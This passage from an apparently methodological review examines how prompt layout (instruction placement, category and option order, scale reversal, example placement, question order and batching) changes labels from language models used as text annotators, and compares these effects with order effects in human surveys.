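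For more than two conditions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression model in which each group of items has its own random offset. The analysis is more complicated if a test sorts the comments into new batches, because each comment then belongs to different groups under the old and new layouts. Shuffling within fixed batches is easier to analyze, and it changes a comment's position while keeping the other comments in its batch the same.

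## Moving instructions and reordering categories

### Placing the instructions

Few experiments move a codebook from above the items to below them and count the labels that change. Lin (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by how their arguments were structured. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." gives a conclusion and then a reason, while other messages give the reason first or leave one of the two unstated. Lin named the four categories tomil, varek, selmo and drava so that the models could not guess their meanings. Without definitions, nine of the ten model configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

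Lin then put identical definitions in one of three places. The *system prompt* holds a developer's standing instructions, the *user prompt* holds the current request, and a *schema* is a machine-readable form that the model has to fill in, with a description attached to each field. In two further conditions, Lin added filler text to the system prompt and put the definitions before or after the filler. The table gives the percentage of correct labels with the models' reasoning mode off.

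| Model | System prompt | User prompt | Schema | Before filler | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

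GPT-5.4 lost 23 points (about 11 of the 48 messages) when the definitions moved from the system prompt to the user prompt. With reasoning switched on, it classified every message correctly with the definitions in either place. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with the definitions in the user prompt. The last two columns are the closest comparison here to moving a codebook up or down a page, and they never differ by more than 5 points (two or three messages). Moving the definitions between the system and user prompts is a less clean test because models may be trained to give the system prompt more weight.

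Lin's test used only 48 messages. Accuracy was nearly the same in all five runs of each condition, but every run used the same messages. For the models that made mistakes, the standard error from the choice of messages is mostly 4 to 7 points. Lin also reports accuracy, which can stay the same when individual classifications change. The made-up category names matter too, because Lin found that on many ordinary tasks the models had already guessed the categories and were right wherever the definitions stood. Placement therefore has little effect when a codebook uses words in their everyday sense.

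Two other experiments moved instructions in tasks other than classification. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) put a one-sentence instruction, to think step by step and box the answer, before or after competition mathematics problems, and scores changed by less than 2 percentage points. *MGAL* (2026) had models fill blanks in long documents, with the block of instructions near the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for those far away. Distance from the instructions may explain both results, if mathematics problems are too short for it to have much effect. If so, moving the instructions would affect the newspaper's classifications less with six short comments than with a batch of long letters.

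The sample prompts in Anthropic's moderation guide put the categories below the messages. Lin points out that an example in OpenAI's documentation puts part of the rule in a schema description: "Type of violation, if the content is violating guidelines. Null otherwise." However, users of one software library have complained that models sometimes ignore such descriptions. None of this is experimental evidence for one position over another. There is too little evidence to say whether a codebook should go above or below a batch of items, so users would have to test the particular model.

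Instructions can also go on both sides of the material. The output reminder that Halterman and Keith put after the news report is a small example. Repeating a whole codebook is more than a layout change, since it adds text and doubles the tokens spent on the codebook. The two copies can also end up different if somebody edits only one. Lin tested an extreme case, in which the system prompt had the correct definitions and the schema attached the same definitions to the wrong categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below chance, so it was mostly following the wrong copy. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, and GPT-4.1 fell by only 3 points. Lin did not test the smaller discrepancies that are more usual in practice.

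### Reordering the codebook

The evidence on category order is better. Reordering the categories is the fourth of Halterman and Keith's seven tests for a model meant to follow a codebook. The model classifies the same documents three times, with the categories in their original order, reversed, and randomly shuffled. The researcher then calculates the percentage of labels that stay the same as under the original order, and Fleiss' kappa across all three runs. The test doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so a researcher can run it at the very start of a project.

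Halterman and Keith reordered the 12 categories of the Pakistan codebook in prompts for four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and all four were sensitive to the order. Three of the models had done well on simpler tests, in which they had to name the category for a definition or example copied word for word from the codebook. These models could evidently find an entry in the prompt, but its position still affected how they classified real reports. Halterman and Keith suspect that the models attend unevenly to different parts of a long prompt, but their test cannot confirm this.

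*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to a harder task. The model reads a news text in which two parties are marked and chooses one of 15 categories for what the first did to the second. Small differences in wording decide the answer. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the category is THREATEN. If he carries it out, the category is PROTEST, and if he ends it after negotiations, it is YIELD.

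He and colleagues wrote two versions of the codebook. The compact one has short definitions, and the enriched one adds examples, notes on the boundaries between categories, and rules for difficult cases. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1) classified 1,033 examples with greedy decoding. The enriched codebook did best by the usual standard, macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the categories). The models averaged 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with the compact codebook and 0.633 with the enriched one.

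They then reordered the entries and classified 312 of the examples again. Reversing the enriched codebook changed 21.2% of the predictions, and shuffling it changed 18.8%. Kappa across the three orders was 0.782. Accuracy hardly changed (0.619 in the original order, 0.625 reversed and 0.640 shuffled), so accuracy alone would not have revealed that order affected the predictions.

A little arithmetic shows what could lie behind these figures. Let *a* be the share of predictions that went from right to wrong after the reversal, *b* the share that went from wrong to right, and *c* the share that went from one wrong category to another. Then

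a + b + c = 0.212 and b − a = 0.006

so *a* can be at most 0.103. Perhaps a tenth of all predictions went from right to wrong and slightly more went the other way. Or perhaps hardly any correct predictions were lost, and nearly all the flips were between two wrong categories. The averages are compatible with either, and with anything in between. For a political scientist who wants to count protests, both are unwelcome, because the same model with the same accuracy yields different data.

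Chance is unlikely to explain much of this. When Rane tested restarts under greedy decoding, fewer than 2% of answers changed, though with a different model and different tasks. He et al. give no intervals for their test, but a Wilson interval for 21.2% of 312 examples runs from 17% to 26%. The larger doubt is whether the result holds for bigger and newer models, which they did not test.

Category order mattered more when the prompt explained less. Reversing the compact codebook changed 25.5% of predictions. A third kind of prompt gave one worked example per category and no definitions, so only the list of permitted labels could be reversed, which changed 35.4% of predictions. Asking the models to reason step by step with the enriched codebook did not make their predictions more stable, and reversing the order changed 25.6% of them. On a simpler task with only two categories, cooperation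 and conflict, reversing the enriched codebook still changed 13.6%.

Before running such a test, researchers should check that the order of the codebook's categories has no meaning. If a codebook tells coders to use the first category that fits, reversing the categories changes the instructions. The codebook used by He and colleagues also has a priority rule, but it states in words that material conflict takes precedence over verbal conflict, so reordering the categories doesn't change the rule. Cross-references such as "see the category above" would need rewriting.

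### Answer options in hard and easy questions

Listing answer options in a different order is a similar operation on a smaller scale. Kamal and colleagues compared it with six other kinds of prompt change, using four families of models. Three of their datasets consist of exam-like questions with correct answers, and the other three ask for opinions or values. For each question and each kind of change, they computed a consistency ratio:

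Cᵢ = max_y nᵢ(y) / Nᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of versions of question i, and nᵢ(y) is the number of versions that received answer y. If a model gives the same answer to three versions out of four, the ratio is 0.75. The mean was 0.913 for paraphrases and 0.407 for changes in option order. Replacing the answer letters with other symbols gave 0.799, and changing spacing and punctuation gave 0.808. The mean for changes in option order was lower on opinion questions (0.328) than on questions with a correct answer (0.485).

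The figure of 0.407 may be too low, however. Kamal and colleagues translated substituted symbols back, but for shuffled options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, which an opinion question does not have. If they compared letters without translating them, a model that always chose the same content would give four different letters over four rotations of four options and score only 0.25 for consistency, while a model that always answered "A" would score a perfect 1. The statistical tables may also contain an error, because the test results for each dataset across all models are identical to those for Gemma alone. The ranking of the seven kinds of change is plausible, but I would not rely on the size of the gap.

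On easy items, the order of the options can have almost no effect on a capable model's answers. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on three sets of short texts, using every rotation of the options, so that each option appeared once in every position. They counted an answer as changed if it differed in any rotation. Even by this strict measure, the model changed its answer on only 1 of 106 texts about sentiment (0.9%), 2 of 82 about hardware failures (2.4%) and none of 58 support tickets. Its accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.4%.

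However, another language model wrote each text to fit a given label, and Khan and Logesh kept only the texts that got the same label in a second, blind pass. This filter removes most ambiguous cases, like the newspaper's comment about people who "come here and ruin everything". The sets are also small, so even with no flips in 58 items, the Wilson interval for the flip rate reaches 6.2%.

Easy items do not guarantee stability. The paper's main subject, Laya, is a much smaller model that scores all the options at once instead of writing an answer. It flipped on 31.7% of the same hardware texts. Over a larger pool of 951 questions it flipped on 25.8%, and it flipped more often when it was less confident. The rate was 54% in the least confident third of questions, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. When Khan and Logesh gave it 12 options with identical descriptions,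 the probability it assigned ranged from 4% to 18% depending on an option's position.

Laya's results also show that testing only a few orderings can miss many flips. Of the 12-option questions that flipped at least once across six random orderings, only 48% flipped within two orderings and 82% within four. The flip rate on 12-option questions rose from 26.7% with six orderings to 35.2% with 24. A single reversal, like the one that changed 21.2% of predictions in He and colleagues' study, therefore gives a lower limit on how many labels would change under at least one ordering.

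### Reversing a numeric scale

Wang and colleagues ran their film-review tests on larger and newer models. They reversed the five-point scale, moved the worked examples, and also reordered the 25 examples. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of labels that changed under greedy decoding. The last two come from runs at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Scale reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Same prompt twice, 0.7 | Scale reversed, 0.7 |
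|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
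| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Reversing the scale did not change significantly more labels than repeating the prompt for four models: the two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3. These models also generated the most hidden text before answering, between 156 and 512 tokens on average, even though the visible answer was a single digit. Longer hidden reasoning leaves more room for random variation to change the result, but it can't be the only explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 126 hidden tokens and its labels differed between repeats for only 4.5% of sentences.

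This reversal changes what the numbers mean, so it is not strictly a layout change. But Wang and colleagues adapt the worked examples to the new scale and convert the answers back to the original one, so a model that follows the prompt carefully should still give the same classifications.

A model's failure could have two causes. Position may have made the difference, since "very positive" has moved from the end of the list to the beginning. Or the model may have reverted to a pattern from the many reviews in its training data, where a high number is good. A tester could separate the two by also printing the original scale from 5 down to 1, which changes only the layout. Li separated the causes in a similar way, using two tests with lettered options.

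A follow-up experiment suggests that habit is part of the answer. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on five datasets, varying one feature of the prompt at a time. With the normal prompt, reversing the scale changed 12.7% of the labels. Deleting the list that explains the numbers raised this flip rate by 48.8 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 3.7. Without the list, only the worked examples showed that 1 now meant very positive, and the model probably kept treating high numbers as good.

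An even larger increase, 59.5 points, came from replacing the numbers with words such as "negative" and "neutral", but this result is suspicious. A word keeps its meaning wherever it stands in the list, so the answers don't need to be translated back after the list is reversed. If the scoring program reversed them anyway, it would have counted a steady "very positive" as a change to "very negative". Wang and colleagues do not print the reversed prompt for word labels, so this error is hard to rule out. Until somebody checks, the result is a poor reason to prefer numbers to words.

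### Moving and reordering worked examples

Reordering worked examples is a cleaner test than reversing the scale because it leaves the definitions unchanged. Wang and colleagues arranged the same 25 examples from very negative to very positive, in the reverse order, and in mixed orders. Between 10.0% and 33.0% of the labels changed across these arrangements. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus changed the fewest labels, and Llama 4 Maverick changed the most. Only the reversed scale was compared with repeated runs, so we don't know how much of the change from reordering examples is ordinary variation between identical runs. This matters most for models with long hidden reasoning, where greedy decoding may not keep that variation low.

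The highest rate in the table, 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from moving all the examples after the test sentence, which also cut that model's accuracy by 26 points. In this prompt, the test sentence comes right after the instructions, followed by the word "Label:" and a gap. The prompt then ends with 25 other sentences that already have labels, so the model has to infer that it should fill the gap near the top. Some of the flips may therefore reflect confusion about which sentence needed a label. Testing a version with "Now label the first sentence" at the end would help show whether they do.

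*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) found the same general tendency with ten open models and eight tasks. The study put the block of examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. Examples in the system prompt gave higher accuracy and steadier predictions than examples in the user's message. Examples at the very end of the user's message often changed the model's answers without making them more correct. The effect was strongest in smaller models. On this evidence, putting examples before the items is a sensible default, but no single position was best for every model and task.

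The experiments with Qwen3-8B suggest that the number of examples also matters. With five examples per category, moving all of them after the test text changed 54.0% of the labels, and moving half of them changed 48.6%. With one example per category, these rates fell by 6.3 and 20.2 percentage points, respectively. Leaving out the examples altogether raised accuracy by 7.1 points, but reversing the scale then changed 6.9 percentage points more of the labels. Results varied considerably between datasets and between random choices of examples, so small differences deserve little weight.

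Reducing the number of categories made the larger difference. Wang and colleagues merged the five levels of the two review datasets into three (negative, neutral and positive) and then into two. Accuracy rose by 25.0 and 43.9 points, and the flip rates for all the rearrangements fell by 16 to 49 points. Part of the improvement came from the merging itself, because "positive" and "very positive" can no longer be confused once they are the same category. For the two-category version, they also removed the neutral texts, which must have included many of the borderline cases.

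More accurate models often changed fewer labels when the prompt was rearranged, but not always. Gemma 4 12B was 13.4 percentage points more accurate than Qwen3-8B and changed fewer labels under every rearrangement. The version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering was 3.0 points more accurate than the ordinary version. Its share of changed labels was 21.0 points lower than the ordinary version's when the examples were moved after the text, but 9.4 points higher when the scale was reversed.

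## Reversing the order of questions

Reversing two questions, unlike moving the codebook, also changes which label the model writes first, and that label then becomes part of the input for the second label. Asking each question in its own prompt would avoid this, but the cost grows with the number of questions. According to *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 requests with one text and one variable per request, but 4,000 with 25 texts and all four variables per request.

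### How one label can affect the next

Comment 5 ("Typical. They come here and ruin everything.") is a close call on both questions. Suppose the model gives the four possible pairs of labels these probabilities, whichever question comes first:

| | HATE | NOT HATE |
|---|---|---|
| OFFENSIVE | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| NOT OFFENSIVE | 0.02 | 0.38 |

If the offensiveness question comes first, OFFENSIVE has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding writes it. Given that label, HATE has a probability of 0.33/0.60, or 0.55, so the comment is labelled offensive hate speech. If the hate-speech question comes first, NOT HATE has a probability of 0.65 and is written first. NOT OFFENSIVE then has a probability of 0.38/0.65, or 0.58, so both labels change. Greedy decoding can therefore give different results in the two orders even when the probabilities of the pairs are the same. Under sampling at a temperature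 of 1, the frequency of each pair would be the same in either order.

A real model's probabilities may depend on the order as well. Writing o for the offensiveness label and h for the hate-speech label, the probability of a pair is

p(o) · p(h | o) in one order, and p(h) · p(o | h) in the other.

These products are equal for a single fixed distribution. But a language model computes the factors from two different prompts, and its design does not guarantee that the products will match.

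In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of the first answer. He asked 22 open models a question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted either Yes or No as the model's own reply, and then asked a different question about chess. The two conversations differed only in that one token. Switching it changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, a very small model.

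The direction of the effect varied. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, an earlier Yes made a second Yes less likely for more than half of the question pairs. Some of these pairs are natural opposites, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby, so this isn't necessarily an error. But in one Qwen model, the share of pairs in which the second answer shifted toward the first rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told the model to act as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. Because he inserted the first answers, the experiment shows how an earlier answer can affect a later one, but it doesn't measure how often a model's own labels have this effect in ordinary classification.

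The first question may also set a standard of comparison for the second. After a question about hate speech, "Whoever drew this route is an idiot" may seem too mild to count as offensive. A related problem is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression on one point affects the ratings on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it as a reason to have models judge one criterion at a time.

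### Order effects in human answers

Survey researchers have known for decades that question order can change people's answers. In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters. The share was 73% among people who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Stark et al. recount this experiment in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* and attribute one kind of order effect to a norm of evenhandedness. They tested two classic effects on 25,640 people in 12 countries and found them in the countries that met the conditions they had proposed as necessary.

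Question order can also bring answers closer together. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when they were asked about him first, and 57% when they were asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he followed Clinton. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first, but only 3 points when each came second. In other cases, people seem to leave out of an answer what they have already covered in an earlier one. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone survey in Oregon and Idaho in which answers about the state's economy changed after a question about the local economy. Schuman and Presser, whose *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981)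 is a classic work on such experiments, warned that order effects can be very large and are difficult to predict.

Question order also affects how people label texts. In an experiment reported in *Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they labeled offensive hardly changed (33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second).

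Kern, Eckman and colleagues followed this up in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) with 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task and collected three ratings per tweet in each version.

| Version | Offensive (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
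| Two screens per tweet, offensiveness first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensiveness | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensiveness for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

In both pairs of versions that differ only in order, annotators labeled slightly more tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first. They labeled more tweets as offensive when the offensiveness question came first only if they finished one question for all their tweets before starting the other. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work in the second round, an explanation that would not apply to a language model.

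### The same tweets in seven language models

Reiter and colleagues used the same 3,000 tweets to test seven models under their twelve task designs. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tweets that received each label when a model answered both questions in one prompt instead of in separate prompts.

| Model | Offensive, offensiveness first | Offensive, hate speech first | Hate speech, offensiveness first | Hate speech, hate speech first |
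|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +6.8 | +5.0 | −5.5 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | −2.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +3.2 | +2.7 | +11.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.4 | +1.6 | −1.4 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.1 | +0.2 | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +7.5 | +3.8 |
| All models | +2.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Each of these figures compares joint with separate questioning, so the order effect is the difference between the two joint versions. On average across the models, asking about offensiveness first instead of second raised the share of offensive labels by 1.6 points and the share of hate-speech labels by 3.0 points. The models therefore applied the hate-speech label less often when the hate-speech question came first, whereas the human annotators had applied it more often.

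The effect varied widely between models. Mistral Large 3 labeled 11.3 percentage points more tweets as hate speech when asked about offensiveness first, a net change of about 340 tweets out of 3,000. Mistral Medium 3.5, from the same company, labeled 4.9 points fewer. For GPT-5.4 the net difference was only 1.0 point. When Reiter and colleagues allowed the effects to vary by model, the average effects of both joint versions were no longer statistically significant, so these averages are a poor guide to how a model outside the seven tested would behave.

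Chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences, since repeating a design typically changed the shares by only about 0.4 points. The quirk of greedy decoding in the example of comment 5 can't explain them either, because the models sampled at a temperature of 1. The probabilities themselves must have depended on the order of the questions.

Comparing the coefficients for each model can separate the effect of order from the effects of the other design choices. In the next table, "average change" is the average with direction included, so increases in some models cancel decreases in others, while "average size" is the average regardless of direction. All figures are in percentage points.

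| Change in design | Offensive: average change | Offensive: average size | Hate speech: average change | Hate speech: average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness first instead of hate speech first | +1.6 | 1.7 | +3.0 | 5.0 |
| Both questions in one prompt (mean of both orders) | +1.9 | 2.2 | +0.8 | 3.5 |
| Request for confidence scores | +2.3 | 2.3 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Six tweets per prompt instead of one | −5.9 | 5.9 | +1.8 | 4.8 |

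Reversing the questions typically changed the share of tweets labeled as hate speech about as much as putting six tweets in a prompt did, but for offensive language, batching had a much larger effect than order. The choice of model mattered more than either, since GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labeled 39.8%. The drop in median kappa from 0.91 between runs to 0.76 between designs therefore reflects several kinds of change, including question order.

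As with offensive language, task design and model choice account for most of the uncertainty in the estimated share of hate speech. The margin of error is ±1.7 points for sampling alone, ±11.4 when runs and task designs are included, and ±17.7 when model choice is also included.

### How the models compare with people

To see whether people are as sensitive, Reiter and colleagues compared the five human versions with the six model designs that did not request confidence scores. Across the human versions, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for the share of offensive tweets and 2.7 points for hate speech. Across the model designs, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times as large.

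The comparison is rough because the human and model designs differ. No human version showed six tweets at once, and no model design asked one question about all the tweets before asking the other. Different people also worked on each human version, so some of the human variation comes from the annotators rather than the design. If anything, the comparison would therefore understate how much more sensitive the models are.

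Asking both questions together had opposite effects on people and models. Putting the questions on one screen lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points. For the models, Reiter and colleagues report an increase of 2.7 points when the prompt asked about offensiveness first and 1.1 points when it asked about hate speech first. In either case, a pilot study with human annotators would have been a bad guide to how the models would react.

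### Whether confidence reveals unstable labels

If a model's confidence scores identified the tweets whose labels depend on the design, a researcher could have people check just those tweets. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores cannot replace a comparison of designs, but their evidence is mixed.

They first measured calibration, which compares stated confidence with actual agreement. If a model reports 90% confidence for a group of labels, and 90% of them match another set of labels, the calibration error is zero. For offensive language, the average error was 0.074 against another run of the same design, 0.050 against another design, and 0.218 against an individual human annotator. For hate speech, the corresponding errors were 0.096, 0.059 and 0.163. Confidence was thus a better guide to the model's agreement with itself than to its agreement with a person, and it matched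 agreement across designs at least as well as agreement across runs.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated on average without being lower for the unstable tweets. The AUC measures the probability that a randomly chosen tweet whose label changed across designs had lower confidence than a randomly chosen tweet whose label stayed the same, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The values ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 on both questions, which is high enough to help choose which tweets to check. For Mistral Large 3, the AUC was 0.91 on offensive language but 0.77 on hate speech, where 37.9% of its labels changed in at least one design.

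These values use each tweet's average confidence, which is steadier than the single score a researcher would get from one prompt. The scores also depend on the design, since putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the average confidence in offensiveness labels by 6.6 points. Asking for scores also changed some labels. Even with a perfect list of unstable tweets, the researcher would not know how far the overall share of hate speech would move under another design.

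### Prompts with many questions

Researchers often code far more than two variables. In their second study, Pipal and colleagues had eight models code tweets about content moderation on 4, 10 or 25 variables at once, usually with 25 tweets per prompt. Experts had coded four of the variables, such as a tweet's topic and its stance on an American internet law. The others, such as sarcasm, were included only to increase the models' workload.

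With up to 10 variables, accuracy on the four expert-coded ones stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the accuracy with one variable per prompt for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 variables, the other seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. (Pipal and colleagues tested batch size in a separate study.)

To check whether prompt length explained the loss, Pipal and colleagues also tested a four-variable prompt padded with background text to the length of the 25-variable prompt. The models did as well with it as with the short four-variable prompt. Pipal and colleagues conclude that handling many coding schemes at once causes the loss. However, the 25-variable prompt also requires more output, 625 labels for 25 tweets instead of 100, and each label becomes input for the next. The padded prompt does not separate the effect of the extra rules from that of the extra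 labels.

The design included a test that placed the four expert-coded variables at the beginning, middle or end of the codebook. The article gives no figures for this test and refers readers to its replication package. Its accuracy results therefore support combining up to about ten variables, but they do not show that the order of the variables does not reduce accuracy.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, on scores instead of categories. Six open models rated stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, from 1 to 5, with all the criteria in one prompt. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of criteria and its reverse, so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions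 averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and dataset, and reached 0.80 for one criterion. Gaps of this size can change decisions that depend on a cut-off.

Newer models may be less sensitive to question order. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four models score one description of a new company on ten criteria, from 0 to 100, with 30 runs per condition. Reordering the criteria significantly changed all ten scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only five for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5-mini. The distribution of the 30 scores moved by an average of 6.8 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for GPT-5. Asking about each criterion separately instead of jointly still changed eight of GPT-5's scores. These results come from a single text, and another company might have produced a different pattern.

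### Questions whose order made little difference

Kang tested 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old opinion polls, on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and reversing the order barely changed the model's answers for four of them. For each pair, he added up the changes in the probability of a given answer to each question, giving a total between 0 and 2. The total was below 0.03 for those four pairs and at least 0.3 for the other fourteen, reaching 1.37 for one.

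These extremes arose partly because, for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model usually gave one answer a probability above 0.99. Changing the order therefore tended to have either no effect or a large one. The total also depended on which letter stood for which answer. For one pair, it was 1.36 when A and B had their original meanings and 0.19 when Kang swapped them.

A small order effect in people does not imply a small one in models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether questions about nearby or distant housing came first in a survey experiment on affordable housing. The order shifted the estimated effect of proximity by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models. Among people, the shift was 0.036 and not significantly different from zero. However, its confidence interval extended beyond 0.2, so people may have been as sensitive to order as the models with smaller shifts.

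Some of Kang's stable pairs became unstable when he changed the rest of the prompt. He retested three of the four, telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year. One pair still showed almost no order effect, but the total rose to 0.47 for another and to 1.00 for the third.

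## Shuffling the items that share a prompt

When a model answers two questions about one comment, only one earlier label can influence the second answer. In a batch of 25 comments with one question each, the last label can depend on 24 earlier labels and the texts of 24 other comments. People who batch comments usually assume that a label doesn't depend on the other comments or their labels, a property Xie and Alanwar call *separability*.

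They write the context of an item as c = (s, N, ω). Here s is the item's slot, N is the set of its neighbours (the other items in the batch), and ω is the order in which the neighbours appear. If Yᵢ(c) is the label of item i in context c, separability means that

Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′)

for every item and any two of its contexts. A weaker version applies to decisions. Suppose the newspaper removes every comment rated 2 or higher on a harm scale from 0 to 4. A change from 3 to 4 alters the label but not the decision, because both ratings are above the *decision threshold*, the point on the scale from which a comment counts as harmful.

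To test this, one can sort the same items into random batches twice and count the decisions that differ. If the model labels comment 5 as hate speech in a share p of all possible contexts, its label differs between two random batches with probability 2p(1 − p). The same formula applies to two sampled runs of one prompt. This probability is zero only if p is 0 or 1. The expected flip rate is the average of these probabilities over all items, so apart from numerical noise, it is zero only if no decision depends on the context.

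### The case for batching

Batching can cut costs substantially. Pipal and colleagues estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four variables with a mid-priced model costs about $337 with one tweet and one variable per request, but less than $50 with 25 tweets and all four variables per request.

The first study tested whether larger batches make the labels less accurate. Eight models coded 3,962 tweets about content moderation, one variable at a time, in nine batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. For six of the models, putting 100 tweets in each prompt instead of one lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and cut token costs by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets per prompt, while the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at that size. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more and returned many unusable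 answers.

On a variable with six topics, several models did *better* in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets in a batch may have shown the models what range of topics to expect. If so, those tweets influenced the labels and, in this case, improved them.

Pipal and colleagues consider batches of 25 to 100 safe for most current models, and note that human coders disagreed with each other on 6% to 21% of the tweets. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* describes a project that also settled on 25 titles per prompt after pilot tests. Pipal and colleagues measured how often the labels were correct, but they shuffled the tweets only once and used that order throughout, so their study cannot show how many labels would have changed in a different order.

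### The same items in new batches

Xie and Alanwar measured those changes on three tasks of 2,000 items each. In the first, the models rated social-media comments for harm from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counted as harmful. In the second, the models graded students' short answers to science questions as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and the decision was whether an answer was correct. In the third, they estimated from a review's text how many stars the customer had given, and the decision was whether there were at least four.

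Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters labeled each of the 2,000 items alone and in batches of 25. The batches came from three random partitions of the items, with 80 batches in each. Four larger models did the same for harm and grading. All of them used greedy decoding.

For comparison, Xie and Alanwar also made trivial changes to one partition without moving any items. They renamed the items' keys (from c0 to m0, for example), reworded the instruction, or had the model process the same prompts one at a time instead of together. The last change shows the effect of numerical noise, which altered 0.5% to 2.1% of the smaller models' decisions on harm and grading. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed in a new partition ("new") and under whichever trivial change had the largest effect ("trivial").

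| Model | Harm, new | Harm, trivial | Grading, new | Grading, trivial | Stars, new | Stars, trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
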